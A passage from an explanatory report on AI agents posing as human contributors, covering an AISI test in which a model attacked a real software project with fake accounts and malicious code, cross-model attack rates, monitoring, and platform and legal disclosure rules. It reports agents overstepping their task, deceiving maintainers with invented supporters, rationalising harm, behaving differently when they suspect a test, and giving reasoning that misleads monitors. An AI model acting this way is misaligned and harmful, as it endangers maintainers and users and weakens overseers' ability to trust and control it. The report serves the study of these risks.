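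With about four of the 16 added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, which the original test had lacked, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. They found those three runs concerning, but the explicit prohibition worked far better than facts from which the model should have drawn the same conclusion.

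Information about real people sharply reduced attacks in Anthropic's early replays but made no difference in AISI's simulations. Timing probably explains much of the difference. AISI's simulations began when the model was about to submit its malicious code, and the information also had almost no effect in Anthropic's replays from the middle of the attack. The form of the edit may also matter, since Anthropic put a concern about harm into the model's own reasoning, while AISI put facts into the model's notes and left it to reason from them.

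AISI's explanation is "motivated reasoning", meaning the model reached whatever conclusion let it finish the task. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the errors had come from simple confusion, some should have supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model.

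People use several of these arguments when trying to recognise AI accounts. Mythos 5 mistook the real maintainer for an artificial persona because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, the maintainer's profile mentioned AI tools, and the maintainer approved their own changes within about a minute. The instruction file appeared as a reason in 90% of answers. Järviniemi and colleagues reject all these signs because human developers who use AI assistants leave them too. People looking for hidden agents could make the same mistake about this maintainer, so such signs should carry little weight.

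Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 other simulated hacking challenges to see whether the behaviour was specific to one incident. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside its task. For cases where a model did not try, the last column gives the main reason found in its written reasoning.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
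|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
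| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low rate does not always reflect restraint. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but mainly because it met or expected practical obstacles, so it might behave worse where the obstacles were smaller. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs but attempted delivery in only 8%, and it often reached its text limit before the test ended. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret because its reasoning in 89% of runs described the results it received as fabricated, and it might act differently if it believed they were real.

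Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 almost never attacked in these fresh scenarios, but both often continued the attack when the researchers placed them in the middle of the original incident. That fits Anthropic's idea of momentum. It could also mean that models tend to follow whatever history they receive, since Mythos 5 had begun the attack they were continuing.

Anthropic and AISI disagree most clearly about why Anthropic's newer models behaved better. In Anthropic's replays, these models began the attack in 0% to 13% of cases. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed. AISI is less willing to credit training, because the newer models were also much more likely to reason that someone might be testing their behaviour. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs in the 100 challenges. A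 model that behaves well because it suspects a test may not behave well on a real project.

AISI is right to be cautious, because neither analysis can distinguish between the two explanations. Both analyses also rely heavily on the models' written reasoning and on simulated websites, and Anthropic tested other models on a record that Mythos 5 had produced. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, for independent review.

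Providers may be able to catch such agents through monitoring, but an agent's own explanation can mislead a monitor just as it can mislead a maintainer. Anthropic said that the safeguards on Fable 5, its publicly available model, would have flagged the attack immediately. The Record reports that the smaller model that summarised Mythos 5's reasoning at one point appeared to stop and refuse to assist with social engineering, which hints that such flagging is possible. But Järviniemi and colleagues note that in another Mythos 5 incident, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the problem, because the model's reasoning presented its actions as legitimate.

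### What exposed the agents

In several cases, the agent or its operator had disclosed that the contributor was an AI agent. These disclosures appeared in Kai Gritun's emails, on MJ Rathbun's website and in Tom's answer to the Wikipedia editors. Kai Gritun's case is the most instructive because projects had accepted its code based on its pull requests, as they would for any contributor. Without the emails, the account might have passed for an unusually productive newcomer.

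Mythos 5 did not disclose that it was an AI, and was discovered because its code was suspicious. The GitHub user who tested the code did not need to know whether a person or a machine had written it, so the same test would have caught a human attacker. It would not catch a disguised agent that submits harmless, competent work. Code review protects a project from bad changes, but it doesn't show how many independent people are contributing.

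Review also can't protect platforms that don't require it. In a separate test that Anthropic disclosed in July, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software where authors can publish without a maintainer's approval. Gooding reports that the package ran on 15 real systems and took credentials from a security company's automated scanner before PyPI removed it. Anthropic judged the two incidents about equally serious, but in the AISI case a person had to review the malicious code before it could reach the project's users.

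AISI noticed unusual traffic leaving its own systems. The software project could not have seen this signal, because only the organisation running the agent could monitor that traffic. In the September 2026 reports of agent-run accounts on social networks, the evidence also came from officials, security researchers and the platforms, not from ordinary users who had recognised a machine.

No bot classifier or text detector is known to have exposed any of the agents in these volunteer communities. That isn't strong evidence that such tools would have failed, because volunteer projects rarely use them. But they would have helped little, because the Fedora account had a genuine history, the new accounts had written only a few short messages, and many honest contributors now use AI to write code. Even if a detector had correctly found that a model wrote the bug fix in the AISI case, the maintainer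 would not have learned from this that the fix was malicious or that the supporting user did not exist.

The most useful clue to a false identity in these cases was a contradiction between accounts. A supposedly independent user claimed to have checked the code and found nothing wrong, after someone else had shown that it was malicious. That endorsement was false no matter who wrote it, and the maintainer had good reason to doubt both that user and the code's contributor.

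### Why the cases cannot give a rate

People write case reports about agents that attract attention, such as those that attack a maintainer in public or submit malware, rather than agents that quietly fix spelling mistakes under a human name. The known cases therefore overrepresent agents that behaved badly or disclosed what they were. A competent agent that did neither could work for years without being reported.

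Some cases surface late. Bot Mutiny reports that a Claude model submitted an invented tip about an unsolved homicide to Philadelphia police during a test, and that the police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. Any count of incidents will therefore miss those that nobody has yet traced to an agent.

The number of known incidents depends on what counts as an incident. The AISI test could count as 19 (the unsanctioned actions), ten (the runs that contained them) or one (the malicious pull request to an unrelated project). XenoSpectrum warns against treating the 19 actions as 19 incidents. Adding 19 to a list that counts Kai Gritun's 103 pull requests as one case would give a meaningless total.

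AISI knows how many runs it carried out, so it can calculate a rate. Mythos 5 acted against real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent, but they were not, because some agents used accounts and instructions that others had left behind. The rate also comes from one model attempting a hard hacking task with its safeguards off, and AISI says it cannot estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. AISI has begun checking about 40,000 older test runs, which will show how common the behaviour was in its own tests but not how many GitHub accounts belong to agents.

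As with takedown reports, estimating how common disguised agents are would require a random sample of accounts, including ones that nobody suspected. Suppose a project chose 300 recent newcomers at random, examined them all equally carefully and found no disguised agents. It could be 95% confident that such agents made up less than about 1% of newcomers, if its investigation would recognise every agent. If the investigation would recognise only half of them, the limit would rise to about 2%. If the project could not measure how many agents its investigation missed, it could not set a firm limit.

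## Platform rules, human verification and agent credentials

Few volunteer projects have time to investigate a random sample of newcomers. Most sites instead require or encourage automated accounts to identify themselves, and some have started asking suspicious accounts to prove that a person is behind them.

### Who must label what

None of these sites and projects bans automation outright, but they disagree about whether an agent needs a label and what information the label should include.

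| Site or project | Are agents allowed? | Label or disclosure | Who applies it | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Yes, within its rules | [App] | Reddit, usually after the developer registers | Human check, restriction or removal |
| X | Yes, but AI-written replies need approval | "Automated", plus the operator's name | Owner, or X for some accounts | Hidden from search, suspension |
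| Instagram | Yes, including AI-generated personas | "AI-generated profile" | Owner | Loss of recommendations |
| Bluesky | Yes, unless they deceive | "Bot", recommended only | Owner | Moderators decide case by case |
| GitHub | Yes, if a person sets up the account | None required | Not applicable | Removal of content or closure of the account |
| English Wikipedia | Only with approval as a bot | Bot flag | Senior volunteers | Block |
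| Fedora | AI help is allowed, but a person must answer for it | Statement of substantial AI use | Contributor | Review by the project's council |
| Linux kernel | AI help is allowed, but a person must sign off | "Assisted-by" line | Contributor | Maintainers can refuse the change |

X has the most detailed rules. Its *Developer Guidelines* require the owner of an automated account to turn on the "Automated" label, name the operator in the account's bio and link the account to a human-managed one. The account may reply only to people who engaged with it first, and only once per interaction. X's *Automation rules* (2026) also require anyone who wants to run a bot with AI-written replies to get X's written approval first. Approval does not allow the bot to impersonate a human.

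X has also built some of these rules into its software. Since February 2026, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), automated replies sent through X's programming interface fail unless the author of the original post has mentioned or quoted the replying account. X also offers a type of bot account that has no password and can be controlled only with a secret token. X puts "Automated by" and the owner's name on these accounts, so the label doesn't depend on the owner's honesty. But both measures apply only to software that uses the official interface. X bans programs that operate its website the way a person would, but it has to detect them before it can suspend their accounts. The examples in X's *About automated account labels* are bots that find vaccine appointments and warn of disasters, whose owners have no reason to hide the automation.

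Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced the platform's current approach to automated accounts in March 2026. Developers can register their automated accounts to receive the [App] label, and Reddit may ask an unregistered account to confirm that a person is behind it if its behaviour looks automated (PPC Land, 2026). Posting speed is one possible trigger, according to Biometric Update. Reddit already labelled content from apps on its own Developer Platform, and the label would appear on profiles from 31 March (Help Net Security, *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, 2026). In August, The Next Web (2026) reported that Reddit had said third-party apps must move to the Developer Platform. This should leave fewer legitimate bots unlabelled.

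A moderator who runs a script for routine chores might receive the label while writing every comment by hand. Huffman acknowledged this grey area, but he also said, according to Social Media Today, that anyone who sees the label will "know you're interacting with a machine, not a person". He declined to regulate AI-written text across the site, leaving that to individual communities, so a person who pastes a model's answers into their own account doesn't need the label.

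Instagram's "AI-generated profile" label describes the person shown on a profile, not who or what runs it. TechSpot's *Instagram is making it harder for AI-generated personas to pass themselves off* (2026) reports that the company announced the label around the start of September. It replaces "AI creator", which could suggest a real person who makes things with AI. The label is optional, but Instagram will stop recommending a profile to non-followers if it detects an AI-generated person and no label. Net Influencer reports that profiles keep their normal reach if they add the label voluntarily, and that restricted profiles can regain theirs by adding it. People who use AI only as a creative tool are exempt, according to TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real*.

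An operator could therefore run the profile of an AI-generated model by hand and still be expected to label it, while an agent that posts landscapes under a human name would fall outside Instagram's rule. The rule still gives operators a sensible incentive to disclose, because a labelled persona keeps its audience on Instagram, whereas matplotlib rejected the code of the agent that disclosed itself. People whom Instagram wrongly identifies as AI-generated will have to rely on its Account Status page, which creators in a study reported by LSE criticised as opaque and ineffective.

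Bluesky's *Community Guidelines* (2025) ban fake accounts that deceive others about who is behind them, but allow clearly labelled fictional characters. They do not explicitly require bots to be labelled. AT Protocol's *Build an Agent*, the developer guide for Bluesky's network, recommends a label only as "best practice". The guide's sample agent is a fortune-teller told to "Never break character". Someone who asks such an agent whether it is a machine may not get a clear answer, so the label could be their only reliable notice.

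### Rules that require a responsible person

Under GitHub's *Terms of Service*, in force since April 2026, a person must create every account. That person may set up a "machine account" used only for automated tasks and is responsible for what it does. Each person may have one free personal account and one free machine account. The account rules require a valid email address but no public label, and a real name is usually optional. GitHub may therefore have a way to contact an agent's owner while the maintainers reviewing its code see only an ordinary username. If a person set up the Kai Gritun account, failing to mention AI on its profile did not break these account rules. The rules do prohibit an agent from registering its own accounts and one person from running several free personas.

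Wikipedia blocked an agent called Tom under its rules, although the agent had disclosed that it was an AI. Tom had stated on its user page that an AI operated the account and that it took responsibility for checking its own work, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. Gizmodo reports that its owner had told it to edit Wikipedia, but that it chose the articles and made the changes without human approval. Before the block, one editor had silenced it by posting a string of characters that triggers safety features in Claude. That test works only on one company's models, and an account could also go silent because its human owner is offline. The agent kept running after the block and answered a question on its own talk page about a week later.

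English Wikipedia then tightened its guideline on AI-written text. The old version prohibited only new articles generated from scratch. The new one lets editors ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own, according to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the change, was concerned about agents as well as people, because an agent can keep editing all day and night.

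Fedora and the Linux kernel allow machine-written material but require a person to take responsibility for it. Fedora's council approved a policy in October 2025 that treats the contributor as the author of whatever they submit and requires disclosure when a significant part comes unchanged from an AI tool. Under the kernel's guidance for coding assistants, contributors should name the tool in an "Assisted-by" line. Agents must not add the "Signed-off-by" line, in which a contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code. An autonomous agent therefore can't comply with the kernel's rule by itself, but it can add a "Signed-off-by" line with a human name that looks the same as a real one.

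### How well platforms enforce their rules

In *Social Media Bot Policies* (2024), Radivojevic and colleagues tried to publish a harmless test post from a bot on each of eight platforms and succeeded on all eight. X, Reddit and Mastodon presented no real obstacle, while Meta's platforms suspended three attempts before one worked. The audit predates Reddit's human checks and X's block on replies. It shows only that an account could publish one post, not that it could keep a persona for months.

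The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research organisation in Latvia, tested whether platforms remove fake activity. For *Falling Behind* (2019), it bought about 54,000 comments, likes, views and followers on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube for €300. Roughly four in five were still there four weeks later. The researchers also reported a sample of the accounts that had supplied them, and 95% of those were still active after three weeks. Fake likes are much simpler than an agent with a persona, so these results mostly show how little platforms did about an easy problem in 2019.

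The University of Zurich's experiment on r/changemyview accidentally provided a test closer to the present problem. The Washington Post (2025) reported that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of the 34 accounts within two weeks, hiding their posts from others without telling the accounts' owners. Reddit caught 62% of a known set of accounts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 76% if it caught each one independently. The detections may not have been independent, because one team ran all the accounts and a single shared signal could have exposed several at once. The false positive rate is also unknown, because nobody knows how many real people Reddit shadow-banned in those weeks. Even so, the result is better evidence than Reddit's count of 100,000 bot accounts removed per day, which doesn't show how many it missed.

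For Bluesky, the only figures on labelling come from an informal blog. The network introduced an automation label in March 2026, and astral100 found that about 59% of the agents it tracked used it. That is probably too high, because a labelled agent is easier to find. Suppose that the blog found every labelled agent but only a share *c* of the unlabelled ones. The true share with a label would be

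0.59 / (0.59 + 0.41/*c*)

The share of all agents with a label would be 42% if the blog found half of the unlabelled agents, but only 13% if it found a tenth of them. In another post, astral100 describes how a Bluesky user asked several undisclosed bots to add the label. One complied within hours. Two did not, including the one with the most to lose from the label, an invented persona with more than 5,000 followers. Three accounts are too few to give a compliance rate.

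Some agents might identify themselves if their makers built them that way. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, compiled by academic researchers from public information about 30 prominent agents, found that most had no documented default of telling users or third parties that they are AI. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent stood out because it signed its web requests cryptographically. Missing documentation doesn't prove that an agent conceals what it is, and a provider's default does little if an operator can tell the agent to pose as a person. But an operator who never thinks about disclosure will usually accept the default, so changing it could lead many agents whose owners mean no harm to identify themselves.

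### How a personhood credential works

Reddit is considering three ways to check that a person is behind a suspicious account, according to PPC Land. The least demanding is a passkey, a log-in key stored on a device and unlocked by a physical action such as a touch. This suggests that a person was present, but one person could unlock passkeys for many accounts. The second is a service such as World ID, which uses biometrics to check that each user is a different person without asking for a name or document. The third is a check of government ID, which Reddit called the "least secure, least private, and least preferred" option and would use only where the law requires it.

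The idea behind World ID is a personhood credential, a digital proof that an account belongs to a real and distinct person, without revealing which one. Adler and colleagues set out two requirements in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and nobody should be able to use the credential to trace a person from one site to another. One way to build it works as follows:

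1. A person shows the issuer, perhaps a government office or a company, that they are real and have not enrolled before. They might present a document or have their eyes scanned.
2. Their phone creates a long secret number. The issuer adds a digital signature to it without seeing the number itself.
3. When a site asks for proof, the phone feeds the secret and the site's name into a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The output is the person's pseudonym on that site.
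4. The phone sends the pseudonym along with a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that convinces the site that the issuer signed the underlying secret without disclosing the secret or the signature.
5. The site checks whether the pseudonym already has an account.

In symbols, pseudonym = *F*(secret, site name). A person always gets the same pseudonym on a given site, so they can't open a second account there or return under a new name after a ban. The function produces an unrelated pseudonym on any other site, so two sites can't match users by comparing their lists of pseudonyms, even with the issuer's help.

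This would make large networks of personas more expensive. The 575,000 dormant accounts that Meta found in Pakistan would have required the credentials of 575,000 people. Smaller operations could still rent credentials. If an operator needs 5,000 accounts and people will rent out their credentials for $20 a month, the accounts cost $100,000 a month, which is a serious obstacle for a hobbyist but not for a government. An operator running one agent under one persona could simply use their own credential.

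A thief who steals a phone and can unlock it may be able to use its owner's credential. If the site then bans the pseudonym, the victim loses access too and has no second credential to use. Adler and colleagues suggest that credentials expire and that people renew them with the issuer, which limits how long a stolen or rented one is useful. Frequent renewal is hardest on people who live far from an office or whose documents are out of date.

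Allowing several issuers would help people who can't or won't meet one issuer's requirements. For example, a refugee without a passport might accept an eye scan. But if issuers can't compare their records, they can't tell when they have enrolled the same person. With five such issuers, one person could hold five credentials and open five accounts on a site that accepts them all. A single issuer avoids this problem, but it can shut someone out of every participating site by refusing to enrol them.

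The mathematics protects only the credential. A site can still connect a person's accounts through network addresses, payment details or writing style, and an issuer that scans eyes or passports has to protect the data it collects. Reddit says it will design its checks so that it never receives a user's identity. Many users were not reassured, and some said they would leave if Reddit made identity checks compulsory.

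If a site checks only suspicious accounts, most people never have to prove they are human. For example, if a site has 1,000,000 accounts, 1% of them agents, and its detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, it would ask 9,000 agents and 9,900 people for proof. If 5% of those people can't or won't provide it, 495 of them lose access, compared with 9,900 if the site suspended every flagged account. This makes a check much fairer than a ban when the detector is uncertain. How many agents the check stops depends on the type of proof. An operator could use passkeys to pass the check for a whole group of agents, but a personhood credential would work for only one of them.

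Reddit also plans to use complaints about suspected bots to help decide which accounts to check. PPC Land points out that people could report accounts whose opinions they dislike in order to trigger checks. Honest complaints would also lead to checks on many real people, since people in experiments often mistook each other for machines.

### How an agent credential works

An agent credential instead lets an honest agent prove what it is. The credential is a checkable statement, attached to the agent's account or web traffic, that identifies it as an agent and names who is responsible for it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed identifiers for individual running copies of an AI system, so that someone dealing with an agent could look up information about it or report a problem.

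Engineers are now building part of this into the web. At present, a program tells a site what it is through a line of text called the user agent, which it can fill in however it likes. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a draft standard known as Web Bot Auth that adds a signature:

1. The agent's provider creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
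2. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign the site's name, the time and an expiry time. The draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. The request also carries the address of the public key.
3. The site fetches the public key from that address, or uses a recent copy, and checks that it matches the signature.
4. If it does, the site can recognise later requests from the same address, and allow, limit or block them.

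A valid signature proves only that someone holding the private key signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anybody authorised its actions. A separate proposal at the IETF, which develops internet standards, would add a "Signature Agent Card" describing the agent's identity and purpose. The signature could show that the key holder issued the card, but somebody else would have to check whether the description is true.

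In its basic form, the signature covers the name of the site but not the page or the text the agent posts, so anyone who intercepts it can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. To tie a comment to its signature, the agent must also sign a digest, a short code calculated from the text. The draft leaves this optional because most automated traffic only reads pages. A platform would be wise to require it for accounts that take part in discussions.

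Other users never see the signature, so they would benefit only if the platform used it to show a label, such as Reddit's [App] or X's "Automated by". The draft also discourages keys that belong to one identifiable person, since sites could use them to track that person, and prefers keys that represent a company or role. That works well for a large provider, but an agent that attacks a maintainer may belong to a hobbyist, and a key in the provider's name wouldn't identify which customer to contact. The provider could keep a private record of which customer runs each agent and release it after a serious complaint.

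If someone steals the private key, the provider can remove the matching public key from its list, but sites will accept the stolen key until they refresh their copies of the list. The draft has no faster way to cancel a stolen key. It also cannot stop a badly behaved agent from abandoning its address and starting again at a new one. Meunier and Major say they designed the system for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

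### False claims in both directions

The November 2026 report on Cequence's data, which Pogorelec summarised, describes both kinds of false claim. At a marketplace, password attackers using an AI agent's name made about one and a half times as many visits in one week as all the genuine agents Cequence counted across five industries. At a telecom carrier, an agent posing as a browser went from about 100 requests a day to at least 19,000 within three weeks.

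An agent credential can expose a visitor that falsely claims to be a particular agent, but not an agent that claims to be human. If the real agent had signed every request, the marketplace could have rejected any visitor that used the agent's name without a valid signature, and the attackers would have needed the provider's private key. Signatures would not have helped the carrier, because an agent that wants to look like a browser can leave its requests unsigned. Meunier and Major warn against drawing any conclusion from a missing signature, since most web traffic has none.

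A site could treat every visitor without a personhood credential as a machine. This would catch disguised agents unless their operators lent them credentials. It would also misclassify people who have no credential or don't want to use one, which in the early years would be nearly everyone.

Cequence recommends judging visitors by their behaviour and requiring extra checks only for risky actions such as payments. The marketplace attackers, for example, visited only the sign-in page and failed every time. At another company, behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days, about 82% of which had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. However, Cequence sells this kind of analysis, and password attacks are far more repetitive than a persona's conversations. The advice about risky actions is easier to apply to personas, since a software project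 could ask for stronger proof only from contributors who want permission to approve changes.

### Vouching by people who know each other

Volunteer communities can also rely on members to vouch for newcomers. Debian, another project that produces a version of Linux, has long required each prospective member to have existing developers sign their encryption key, normally after meeting in person and checking identity documents. Any message later signed with that key comes from whoever holds it.

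How well vouching protects a project depends on how freely members can vouch. Suppose each member can admit three newcomers, who can immediately do the same. One dishonest or stolen account could admit three agents, which could admit nine more, which could admit another 27, for a total of 39. If newcomers must wait a year before vouching, the same account can admit only three agents in that year. If two established members must vouch for each newcomer, one bad account can't admit anyone alone. A public record of who vouched for whom also helps the project decide which other accounts to examine after it finds a deceptive one.

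Vouching needs no company or government, but it favours people who already know a member or can afford to travel to a conference. A talented student in a country with no other contributors may know nobody who could vouch for them. The public record also reveals who knows whom, which could endanger contributors living under hostile governments.

Members need to be clear about what they are vouching for. Someone who has worked with a contributor online for a year can vouch for the contributor's code but may have no evidence that the contributor is human. Online praise from supposed users is weaker still because, as in the XZ Utils and Mythos 5 cases, there may be no proof that the supporters are separate people. An in-person meeting is much harder for an agent to fake, although the person who attends could later hand their account to an agent.

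### A real person with a machine-written account

A check at sign-up cannot show who writes an account's later posts. The person behind the account can prove that they exist, then connect an agent the same day and never read what it publishes. An agent using someone else's established account, as happened at Fedora, would inherit any proof the real owner had already given. Pogorelec's report on the telecom carrier suggests that even repeated checks may not be enough, because the disguised agent signed in and completed multi-factor authentication, which is meant to confirm that the account's owner is present.

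A site could demand a touch or a face scan before every post. People who write their own posts would find this tiresome, and an operator could still approve a hundred machine-written comments without reading them. The Linux kernel's sign-off rule has the same weakness, since someone can sign to accept responsibility for code they don't understand.

Personhood credentials do help with the narrower problem of counting how many people are behind a set of opinions. On a site that requires them, an operator running ten personas needs ten people's credentials, which makes it harder to invent a second user to endorse a change. However, an agent using its operator's credential would still pass. The site would correctly count one person, but its other members would still be wrong about whose judgement they were hearing.

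## What the law requires bots and AI systems to disclose

A site's labelling rules bind only the people who accept its terms, and the site's harshest penalty is usually closing the account. A law can also bind the company that built the agent and impose fines. But legislators mostly had sales bots, chatbots and deepfakes in mind, so their laws cover agents posing as independent contributors unevenly. The table shows the main duties in force in December 2026.

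| Law | Who bears the duty | Trigger | Required disclosure | Main exemptions | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1001 | Whoever uses the bot | Intent to mislead, tied to a sale or a vote | That it is a bot | Platforms and web hosts | Public prosecutors, through general law |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Provider | An AI system that interacts directly with people | That it is an AI system | Obvious cases, authorised police work | National authorities, EU AI Office |
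| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Provider | Generated text, images, audio or video | Machine-readable mark | Source code, standard editing, authorised police work | National authorities, EU AI Office |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Deployer | Deepfakes, and unreviewed text on public matters | Visible label | Personal use, authorised police work | Mainly national authorities |
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Very large platforms and search engines | Systemic risks from the service | No set wording | Smaller services | European Commission |
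| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms and users | Synthetic content online | Visible label and hidden metadata | Unlabelled copies on request, under conditions | Cyberspace Administration and other departments |

### California's requirement of intent

California's governor approved the state legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) in September 2018. The law firm Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019) describes it as the first American law of its kind, effective 1 July 2019. The law defines a bot as an automated online account where all or nearly all of the actions or posts are not the work of a person. An AI agent that runs its own account fits that definition, but an account whose owner writes half the posts probably doesn't.

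Using an undisclosed bot is not an offence in itself. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, someone breaks the law only if all of the following are true:

1. They use a bot to communicate online with a person in California.
2. They intend to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity.
3. They do so in order to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication.
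4. Their aim is to encourage a commercial sale or purchase, or to influence a vote in an election.

Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable, as long as the notice is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot interacts with.

A hotel would meet all four conditions if it ran an agent that posed as a recent guest and praised rooms that don't exist. If the agent describes the rooms accurately and lies only about being a guest, the third condition is harder to prove, because a court would have to decide whether a false identity also makes the content deceptive.

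The fourth condition excludes much of the conduct that worries platforms and volunteer projects. The University of Zurich's accounts on r/changemyview tried to change people's opinions, but they sold nothing and sought no votes. Posts blaming data centres for high electricity bills would fall outside the law unless a prosecutor could connect them to a particular election. The law would also not cover an agent's public attack on a matplotlib maintainer.

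SB 1001 places no duty on platforms or web hosts. It also creates no dedicated regulator or penalty, so the attorney general and local prosecutors have to enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition. No agency has to report how often anyone invokes the law, which makes its effect hard to judge. Proving intent would often require access to the operator's private instructions to the agent.

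Assemblymembers Lori Wilson and Mia Bonta tried to widen the law in 2025 with AB 410, which would have required bots to identify themselves at first contact and answer truthfully when asked what they were. California Legislature's *California AB 410* (2025) also adds a definition of generative AI that covers text, images, video and audio. The Assembly passed the bill, but a Senate committee held it back on 29 August 2025, the last action listed in California Legislature's *CA AB410* (2025). The two-year session has since ended, so the intent requirement still stands.

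California has gone further for companion chatbots. Since January 2026, SB 243 has required their operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. The law applies to chatbots that meet a user's social needs over time, which would not normally include a coding agent.

### The EU duty to identify an AI system

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI system, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 50*. The article applies regardless of anyone's intent. A provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority, which in most cases means the agent's operator.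 Deployers have no duty under the first paragraph of Article 50, which sets out this requirement.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, apply this duty to agents. They list AI bots on social networks and coding agents as examples of covered systems. Interaction means a two-way exchange, which the AI system may start. If a provider can't predict whether its agent will interact with people, it must design the agent to identify itself wherever interaction is reasonably likely.

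In its guidelines, the European Commission also expects agents to disclose the person on whose behalf they act. This would tell maintainers whose judgement they are hearing, which an "AI" label alone does not. But Article 50(1) of the AI Act mentions only disclosing that the system is an AI. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means, so a provider could argue that it need not name the person an agent acts for.

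Each person must receive the notice by their first interaction with the system. Disclosure in emails to some maintainers, as in Kai Gritun's case, would not be enough. A hidden watermark or a statement that appears only in a web address, terms of use or documentation isn't enough either. One prominent notice will usually do, but the agent must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks. A fortune-telling bot instructed never to break character would therefore need an exception for that question.

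The European Commission suggests that agents could prove their identity with the EU's planned digital identity wallets, which can store checkable statements about who an agent is and what it may do. This form of agent credential is an example of good practice, and Article 50 does not require it.

A provider need not disclose that a system is AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person. The European Commission limits this exception to cases with almost no doubt, such as a code-review chatbot that only professional developers can use and that none of them would expect to be human. If an agent uses a human name on a public site, its provider would struggle to show that an ordinary maintainer should have known it was AI, given how often Jones and Bergen's interrogators mistook AI for humans.

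The duty also does not apply to systems that the law authorises to detect or investigate crime, except those the public uses to report offences. Nor does it cover messages that a person properly reviews and sends as the main party to the conversation, though it does cover messages where a person merely could have stepped in.

None of the Act applies to systems built and used solely for scientific research. The European Commission gives the example of researchers who test whether people can tell an AI voice from a human one. An experiment like the University of Zurich's might also qualify, although research ethics and data protection law would still apply.

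### Separate duties on generated content

Article 50(2) requires providers of generative systems to add a machine-readable mark to the text, images, audio and video they produce. They must also give people who may see the content a way to check for the mark. In principle, a maintainer could paste a contributor's message into a provider's checking tool and get a more reliable result than a text detector gives.

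Several exemptions limit how much the marking duty helps on a code-hosting site. Source code and comments integral to it need no mark. Very short outputs, grammar corrections and AI translations are also exempt. Translating one's own posts with AI therefore doesn't trigger the duty, but having a model rewrite a post's structure and meaning does. A mark on a pull request's description, like a text detector's flag, would not show that an agent runs the account.

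One of the two labelling duties that Article 50(4) places on deployers covers deepfakes. The European Commission interprets "deepfake" to include realistic images of people who could plausibly exist, even if they don't, and gives AI-generated personas as an example. A company that gives a fake account an AI-generated portrait may therefore have to label the picture.

The second duty covers AI-generated text that aims to inform the public about matters of public interest, such as politics, health or the environment. The deployer does not have to label the text if a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. Correcting spelling is not enough. The European Commission also expects the responsible editor's identity and contact details to be easy to find, so an operator who publishes under an invented journalist's name could hardly rely on this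 exception.

Neither duty applies to a person who uses AI for purely personal, non-professional activity. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that this exemption covers someone who makes deepfakes privately and spreads them on social media. The exemption ends once they regularly earn money from the activity.

### Dates, code of practice and fines

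Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. A late amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. That extension has expired, and it never covered the duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI.

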